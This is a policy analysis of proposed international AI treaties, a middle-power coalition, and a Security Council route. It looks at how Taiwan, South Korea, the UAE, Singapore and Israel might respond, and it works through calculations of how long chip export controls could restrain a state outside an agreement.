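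Permission to run existing models is one of the main rewards for joining. It rests on an August 2025 judgement that those models could do little to advance AI research. IFP has since found evidence that companies are close to automating that research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can do such work, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. The great powers would then have less to offer smaller states.

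### What joining would cost

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. Both would have to agree to every decision. They could invite other parties to discussions, but those parties could not vote. Amendments would bind every party as soon as the council agreed on them, so a state that joined would give up the protection against later changes that the Vienna Convention normally gives states outside a treaty. Singapore in particular would dislike this. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit states with special leverage over AI development, so South Korea could ask for a seat in return for cooperating on memory chips.

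Taiwan and South Korea would have further reasons to hesitate. Both council members would have to approve each transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between parties, so China could stop ASML from delivering a machine to TSMC or Samsung. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Article VIII restricts research on better AI chips and better ways of making them, and TSMC and SK Hynix rely on such research to stay ahead of their competitors.

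Scher and colleagues propose handling Taiwan's legal status by copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI version would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state, but it would not give Taiwan any say over a council on which China has a veto.

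Leaving would be harder than joining. A party would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For Taiwan, that would mean giving up TSMC's most valuable factories. In the condition A + pS > G, the clause greatly increases what a state would lose by leaving. A cautious government would notice this before signing and might decide it was safer to stay out.

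### What happens to a state that stays out

Article I allows only parties to own powerful AI chips or the means to make them. MIRI's *Summary* explains that parties would not themselves have to enforce this ban on outsiders, but would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against outsiders' ASI projects.

Article VI turns this into an export rule, under which officials would by default refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party. Sales of other fairly modern chips, including those in phones, would also need authorisation. A non-party could still rent computing power in a party's monitored data centre, although the commentary mentions banning that as well. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already proposed that only states with certified safety rules be allowed to import the best chips. He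 points out that many steps in the AI supply chain can each be done by only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A separate MIRI essay recommends banning imports of AI services from non-parties, but the treaty articles do not include this ban. Without it, companies outside the treaty could undercut companies inside it by spending less on safety and monitoring. The ban would matter most to a state that hoped to sell AI abroad, as the UAE does.

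Article VIII, which covers people, bars parties from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, or supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues are thinking of cases where a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI adds that researchers who move to a non-party to escape the rules should know they risk arrest. If Israel did not join, an American company could not continue prohibited research through its Tel Aviv office, but Israelis doing the same work for an Israeli company would not break Israeli law.

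Article X encourages parties to gather intelligence on non-parties but does not require it. It also creates challenge inspections, in which a party must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Non-parties have not accepted this duty, so the coalition would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The treaty promises asylum to whistleblowers.

Article XII sets out penalties for parties and non-parties alike, starting with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. If these fail, or in an emergency, parties may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Under the treaty's definitions, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build ASI, so the coalition could treat a South Korean model no larger than DeepSeek-V3 as grounds for action.

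This part of the draft has a weak legal basis. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, but a training run is neither. The parties would promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but a treaty cannot take away a non-party's right not to be attacked.

Taiwan would have the most to fear. The draft forbids using these powers as a pretext for taking territory and requires the council to review each strike, but China could veto any finding against itself. Taiwan would therefore see Article XII as a justification China could readily use for action against its factories, whether or not Taiwan joined the treaty.

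### Why MIRI wants chip-rich states to join early

Export controls work best against states that do not yet have the chips they need. A site with 100,000 H100 processors could exceed the draft's training limit within hours, even if its owner could buy no more chips. MIRI therefore calls it vital for countries that already hold very large numbers of advanced chips to join. The UAE and Israel do not yet hold that many, but both plan to within a few years.

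Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain others, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Even before then, the coalition would have to monitor states outside the agreement, members could secretly move research there, and companies in those states would lobby against joining. MIRI expects the cost of monitoring to be especially burdensome for small states, so it wants the founding powers to pay for most of it early on and to share computing power with newcomers.

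Most chip-rich states depend on trade with the United States, China or both, so MIRI thinks the two countries could persuade nearly all of them. The record of the five states supports this for narrow demands. It is weaker evidence that states could be persuaded to accept a treaty that would let foreign inspectors into every large data centre and stop chip companies from improving their products.

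### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The second draft assumes that Washington and Beijing will not act first. Its drafters gave their reasons in an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They expect that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage will keep growing until the leader can dominate everyone else. A middle power could then do little but ally itself with one superpower and hope, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, that superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. Even then, the smaller state would have no protection against its ally.

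The middle-power draft would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, members would not have to penalise anyone, so early signatories would not face a superpower alone. Members would accept a verification system like the one in the MIRI draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.

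The penalties would grow as an outsider passed agreed red lines in AI research, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group. In extreme cases, the members would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves. As with the MIRI draft, calling research an attack does not make it one in law. The claim is also less believable here, because the likely targets are the United States and China. Israel is the only one of the five believed to have nuclear weapons, and a threat to use them in response to a training run would be vague and suicidal.

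The population threshold would be harder to meet than the economic one. The five states produce about 4 per cent of world output and have little more than 1 per cent of the world's people. Adding the European Union, Japan and Britain would easily take the group past 20 per cent of output, but only to about 9 per cent of population. To meet the population threshold, it would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India would be an unlikely founder because it has few advanced chips to withhold and signed the Pax Silica declaration partly to get more AI.

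### Would the five join?

Taiwan would have to restrict sales to the United States, which buys most of TSMC's chips and is the only country likely to defend the island. Taiwan's February 2026 agreement with Washington also commits it to aligning its export controls with American ones. A coalition of European and Asian countries could not replace either the customers or the protection.

South Korea is in theory a better candidate because it has memory chips to withhold and AI models of its own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests it as a leading member of a much milder coalition, which would pool computing power and jointly buy AI systems for hospitals, railways and power grids. Brookings expects that even this coalition could provoke Washington to attach conditions to chip licences, threaten tariffs or use security ties to discourage members. It advises members not to use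 their place in the supply chain as a weapon, but the middle-power draft depends on their doing so.

The UAE has made the opposite choice. Chatham House says it traded hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, and bargained well. It would lose that access if it joined an embargo of the United States. Israel depends on American weapons and would gain little from joining. Singapore might sign a statement of principle, but it has avoided choosing between the great powers and would be unlikely to embargo both.

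Four of the five also belong to Pax Silica, and Washington may not let them belong to a rival group. In August, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter saying that signatories could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. According to Brookings, the immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the draft does not mention China. It is not known whether Washington sent the letter. More broadly, Tran argues that trade, technology and finance now tie states so closely to the great powers that lasting non-alignment has become very difficult.

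Critics of the middle-power draft make a related objection, that Washington could press each member separately instead of confronting the whole coalition. It might, for example, offer South Korea another year of tool licences or threaten Taiwan with a tariff. South Korea produces about 1.5 per cent of world output, so if it left, a coalition that had only just reached its threshold could fall below it.

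One of the drafters conceded that the first version does not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties would make governments more reluctant to join. To deter South Korea, they would also have to outweigh the loss of American troops, processors and licences, and only losing access to the European market could come close.

The drafters rely more on conviction. A government that expects even a successful American ASI to end its independence has little reason to accept an American bribe. It sees almost no gain, G, in letting the race continue, so its consent is the strongest kind. None of the five governments has publicly said it expects ASI to end its independence in this way. The drafters also accept that time is short, because a superpower that thinks ASI is a few years away may endure any economic penalty to get there first. They hope embargoes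 would at least slow it down while middle powers prepared to deter it militarily.

### Selling help to the United States

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, recommends nearly the opposite. It expects an American company to build ASI and leave other countries far behind. It therefore advises middle powers, naming South Korea and Taiwan among them, to help the United States compete with China and to insist on continued access to the best AI in return. Their companies should get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces should get comparable access.

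To make the bargain hold, middle powers would host data centres, invest in American AI companies and use their models so widely that cutting these countries off would be expensive. They would also build a relationship with China, so they could threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking tools if Washington refused them access. Later, they would demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches, but for the United States and China to use against each other.

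If these measures fail, Forethought proposes that middle powers ask the United States to design its ASI to refuse to help any country crush another. Forethought admits that a binding guarantee would require the United States to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which Americans might consider insane. The guarantee would also be very hard to verify, because outsiders would need to know that nobody could retrain, replace or switch off the system.

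The UAE already follows much of the first plan, and it has worked so far. The threat to turn to China is less useful elsewhere. Taiwan could not make it credibly, since China claims the island, and South Korea would risk its alliance with the United States. Forethought's approach would also speed up the race that the two treaties are meant to stop. Forethought does recommend demanding a slowdown if the United States seems about to dominate the world, but expects that Washington might refuse.

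The approach depends on rivalry between the great powers. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, neither would need South Korean memory to beat the other, and they could jointly pressure Seoul, as the superpowers sometimes did with states seeking nuclear weapons. The five states therefore have the most bargaining power before a deal. Promises of frontier access obtained now would lose much of their value under a limit, so a government that took slowdown seriously would do better to ask for a seat on the council.

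### A Security Council resolution

A third route is a Security Council resolution, which would not require the smaller states to sign anything. In April 2004, after the discovery of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to make it illegal for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials and control their export, transit and financing. A committee collects national reports and arranges help for governments that lack the necessary laws or staff.

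The resolution shows how quickly the Council can act when its permanent members agree. They negotiated among themselves for several months before bringing in the ten elected members. China had a reference to interdicting shipments removed. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the rest of the world, but voted in favour. A treaty with similar duties would probably have taken years to negotiate.

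The United States and China could sponsor an AI resolution along the same lines. It might require every state to license large data centres, prohibit private training runs above a limit and control the export and transit of AI chips. South Korea, the UAE, Singapore and Israel would have a legal duty to comply, while Taiwan, which is not a UN member, would need a separate arrangement.

An AI resolution that copied Resolution 1540 too closely would leave a large gap, because 1540 defines its targets as people and organisations not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A company with a government licence to train a frontier model might fall outside that definition, and so might a state's own laboratory. An AI resolution would have to limit governments as well, which the Council would find much harder to accept.

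A Security Council resolution would need nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Britain is home to Google DeepMind. France is home to Mistral and, according to Brookings, at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica. Neither would want a permanent limit written by two other powers. Russia could demand concessions in an unrelated dispute. The sponsors might win over all three by offering them places on the inspecting body, and a permanent member that dislikes the text can abstain without blocking it.

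Sanctions on a violator would need another Council vote. In 1981 the Council unanimously called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, though in weaker language than Resolution 1540 used. Israel did not place Dimona under safeguards, and the Council imposed no penalty. A resolution could therefore bind the four UN members among the five states without making p, the chance of punishment, much higher for a state with an ally on the Council.

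### The case against signing anything

Some American analysts think their government should avoid any binding limits. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, wrote *AI Dialogue with China* a week before a Trump–Xi summit. The paper supports talks and crisis channels but warns that they can gradually lead to constraints that only honest parties obey.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built without restriction, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. South Africa and Iraq also ran secret programmes. R Street argues that an AI treaty would be prone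 to both kinds of failure, because nothing in AI can be counted the way ships can and lawful research looks the same as forbidden research.

Neither case supports the conclusion as well as it first appears to. Japan gave the two years' notice that the naval treaty required, so its rivals had warning. The United States had not built up to its own treaty limits by 1934, mainly because Congress had not funded the ships. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet deception is a strong argument against agreements without verification, but later treaties on chemical weapons and long-range missiles included inspections for that reason.

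Scher and colleagues also cite the naval treaty, as a precedent for numerical limits and for requiring each party to declare what it owns. In reply to R Street, they argue that a treaty can limit chips as the naval treaty limited tonnage. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive processors from a few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide. Hardware limits would therefore be much easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, which a small team can make in an ordinary laboratory.

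R Street's argument is stronger for research, which needs little equipment that anyone could count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually allow developers to build ASI on widely available hardware, and suggests that governments may do better to channel AI's development than to restrict its capabilities. The MIRI draft would monitor research through interviews, embedded auditors and protected whistleblowers, all of which are less reliable than counting processors.

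R Street also assumes that whoever cheats will gain an advantage. That is true of battleships, and it would be true of AI that its owner could control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to question whether a pause on ASI goes against a state's own interest. A government that expected to lose control of ASI would gain nothing by building it first, but not everyone expects to lose control. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach ASI with more than $53 billion of investment. After a public call for a ban the next month, opponents cited the plan as proof that others would keep racing.

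Governments could test verification before they accept any limit. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that international rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease all began with narrow, practical steps. Under the MIRI draft, the two powers would similarly start by exchanging information about data centres and giving notice of large training runs. R Street would object to the eventual limits, but it could accept joint tests of inspection methods, since these constrain nobody and would show whether its doubts about counting are justified.

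Japan's withdrawal still exposes a weakness in the MIRI draft. A state that leaves must give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The remaining parties could probably force Singapore or the UAE to comply, but nobody could force the United States or China. If either one left, the smaller parties might already have stopped their research and opened their factories to its inspectors.

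## How long control of chips would restrain a state outside an agreement

Under both draft treaties, members would restrain a state that hasn't joined mainly by refusing to sell it AI chips, and milder plans rely on the same method. This works only while training a dangerous model takes more chips than the state can get, and the number needed falls as training methods improve.

### The training-time calculation

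Nvidia's H100 processor can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 per cent of its rated maximum. A training run of 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), the limit in the MIRI draft, therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days. That is 29 days on 1,000 chips, or about seven hours on 100,000.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. After three years, the same ability needs one twenty-seventh as much compute, and 1,000 chips can produce it in about a day. The threefold rate comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

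| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same ability after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.6 days | 125 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 26 hours | 37 |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ FLOP | 42 minutes | 1 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 20 seconds | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the chips share a fast network and rarely fail, and that the state has good data and engineers. It also assumes that the state learns of every improvement immediately, and that improvements help small runs as much as large ones. The last assumption is doubtful, so the bottom two rows probably overstate how much improvements would help the state. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

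### How fast training methods improve

Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about ninefold among the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and finds 16- to 60-fold.

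Estimates disagree partly because companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and partly because developers can tune models to the tests that researchers use to compare them. As a simple check, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which was released five years earlier and used about as much training compute. The newer model did much better on a test of general knowledge. The improvement works out at two- to fivefold a year.

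Many of the gains may also be available only to developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 by training models with and without them. Earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over the period, but they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small runs, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. But their experiments used at most a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, so they are weak evidence of what a state with 1,000 chips could gain.

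*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if compute grows too. In that case, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop improving. But the paper adds that such a developer might find methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do.

AI that does its own research could shorten the time that chip controls restrain a state outside the agreement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. If that happened in such a state, refusing it more chips would not stop the acceleration. But Tadepalli counts only the chips that run the automated researchers,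 and a shortage of chips for experiments and training could still slow the work.

### Open weights and distillation

A state does not need to train a model if it can copy one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but that a few can run it. The weights of the best open models take up about 1 terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, could hold such a model, and the MIRI draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

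A state that downloads an open model also saves the compute needed to train it. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take 1,000 H100s nearly five months. Chip controls are therefore useful only for stopping a state from developing models more capable than those already published.

A state can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the performance of the larger model it was trained from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation is a problem for any agreement that rewards members with access to the best models, because anyone with access can save the outputs and train on them. A state that left could be cut off from new outputs but would still have the ones it had saved.

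Distillation mainly passes on abilities that the stronger model already has. If the great powers capped their own models, distillation could cheaply bring the models of a state outside the agreement up to the cap, but that state would need its own research and compute to go much further.

### Training across many small sites

The internet is far too slow for the constant exchange of results that ordinary training requires. Newer methods let each site train alone for up to several hundred steps before sharing a compressed update. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions this way. Google's system can also combine old and new processors in one run, which would help a state that could not replace its older ones.

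Splitting a training run across sites wastes some compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as one. By the same scaling, dividing 1,000 H100s among 63 sites of about 16 would lengthen the 29-day run to about 65 days. A rule that exempts small clusters would therefore delay a determined state by only a few weeks.

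Volunteers have already trained fairly large models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the MIRI draft's limit. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 participants trained a model in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. A system that tracked only specialised AI processors would miss those cards.

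The largest training runs distributed over the internet that Epoch AI reviewed in December 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade because their organisers could not gather enough processors. Spreading out a run helps a state hide the chips it has without increasing their number.

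Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for unusual transfers. A hostile government could order its own providers not to cooperate, so asking providers would work best in states that have joined the agreement.

### Chips already installed, and a second supplier

Several of the five states already have, or will soon have, enough processors to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without importing more. The 35,000 Blackwell processors that G42 may buy could reach that total in about eight hours, assuming 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each. The 260,000 that Nvidia promised South Korea would need about an hour. Israel's estimated 10,000 would take three days even if they were no faster than H100s. These times assume that each country connected all its chips for one run, but a tenth of them would still finish within about a month.

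Installed chips will eventually fail. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the record of the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That implies losses of about 30 per cent a year. More recent hardware seems to last longer. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a 9 per cent annual failure rate from a Meta study. Goedecke, a technology blogger, cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

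If 9 per cent of processors failed each year, a stock of 1,000 would shrink to about 750 in three years. If 30 per cent failed each year, about 340 would remain. But if training methods became only twice as efficient each year, those 340 could do almost three times as much training as the original 1,000 could at the start. Failures would roughly cancel the gains in efficiency only at the highest failure rate and the slowest estimate of progress, 1.5-fold a year.

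Failures also interrupt large runs. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that big systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with them. A state that could not buy spares would have to set aside some of its working chips, but it would keep using processors that a company would replace. Analysts who give AI chips a useful life of two or three years are mostly describing how quickly better products make them uncompetitive, which matters less to a state that cannot buy those products. Software can also make the A100 two to three times faster than it was at first, according to an investment research firm quoted by Fortune (2025).

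A state outside the agreement might also buy Chinese processors. Huawei produces too few to fill a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but a much smaller shipment could matter. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 in 2025. If 1 per cent went to a non-party, and each did half the useful work of an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. An American-led agreement without China could not prevent such a sale. If China joined, it would have to police Huawei's customers as closely as the United States polices Nvidia's.

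### Finding hidden clusters and following new chips

A very large cluster is hard to hide because it needs so much cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, which use 10 megawatts. At that size, the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The 1,000-chip cluster in the calculation above could therefore escape notice.

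The estimate for satellites rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that hid a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help but have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show which building it is in.

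Koopmanschap and Barten consider it easier to track new chips from the factory than to search for old ones. Each processor enters the tracking system when TSMC or another company makes it, so tracking remains possible even if a dangerous training run needs fewer chips. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production at a handful of factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend focusing on chips, partly because many small data centres can work together as one large one.

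Inspectors could begin by counting chips and installing cameras. Later processors could report their own location. Each chip would sign a message with a secret key, and servers in known places would time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Someone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart warn that most verification methods still need years of research.

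*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a chip registry as feasible in the near term, because few factories make advanced chips. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that tracing every chip's paperwork is not feasible in today's market, with its many resellers and jurisdictions. It proposes tracing a random sample instead. If smugglers had diverted 1 per cent of a shipment, checking 300 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one diverted chip, provided the records revealed the diversion.

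Sampling works less well for small diversions. Broadcom alone shipped processors equivalent to 2 million H100s between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If 2,000 of them went missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance of discovering that one was gone. Those 2,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. An agreement that banned resale and required delivery to registered sites would make it more realistic to track every chip, but companies and customers would have to accept a much more restricted market.

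### The argument for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. They include the spread of hardware, better algorithms, the release of a dangerous model and growing public dependence on AI. The paper rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress, which is estimated at 3- to 60-fold a year. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

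Creating a dangerous model is another of the five, even if its developer never releases it. Training spreads copies of the weights over many processors, so a developer that deleted the model could not prove to other governments that no copy survived. Inspectors would then have to watch every cluster that could run the model.

Barnett finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that governments act before the evidence is clear by requiring new chips to report their location, giving small buyers cloud access instead of hardware, and allowing chipmaking equipment only in places likely to accept inspections.

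The difference in reversibility is a better reason for these measures than the uncertainty alone. Washington could relax a tracking rule that proved unnecessary, but could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The uncertainty does not show how much governments should sacrifice for the measures, since the same argument would apply in any year. Barnett says the burden would be relatively small today, which may be true for the United States. The UAE and Israel, however, would give up much of what they are trying to buy if they had to use American data centres instead of hardware at home.

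### Leading the frontier and reaching a fixed level

Keeping a state from leading the frontier is much easier than keeping it from ever reaching a particular dangerous ability. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. While the race continues, a state with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind the leaders, even as its own models improve.

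Reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, and a state can devote its chips to one 100-day run. The state must wait log(C/c) ÷ log(r) years before it can start a successful run, where C is the compute needed today, c is the compute the state can use in that run, and r is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year.

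| Chips the state can use | Wait if r = 2 | Wait if r = 3 | Wait if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 8.2 years | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 4.9 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |

Cutting a state's chips to a tenth adds the same delay however many it starts with, about one year if methods improve tenfold a year and two if they improve threefold. Slowing the improvement in methods can add more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking monitored training runs for new methods and scanning the use of AI models for forbidden research. If such limits slowed improvement from tenfold to twofold a year, a state with 1,000 chips would have to wait eight years instead of two and a half. The limits would not bind the state's own researchers, but they would leave them fewer foreign discoveries to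 copy.

If the United States and China stop at a certain level of AI capability, a non-party can take the lead by passing that level. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rivals with illustrative numbers. A follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so when the leader stops, the follower slows down too and needs 12 months to catch up. But if compute keeps growing during the pause, a follower that starts to cheat after two years can catch up in less than six months. Export controls on a non-party would slow the growth of its compute, although Gan's model does not include a third state.

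Chip controls would restrain the five states to different degrees. Singapore, Israel and the UAE buy their processors abroad, so the great powers could delay them by limiting further deliveries. Taiwan and South Korea make the processors and memory that the controls depend on. If either stayed outside the agreement, the parties would have to restrict the supply of equipment and software to its chip industry instead.

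The delay would also depend on when the controls began. Israel now has about 10,000 processors, which puts it near the middle row of the table. If the 200,000 it expects by 2030 arrive before the controls begin, it will be well past the bottom row.
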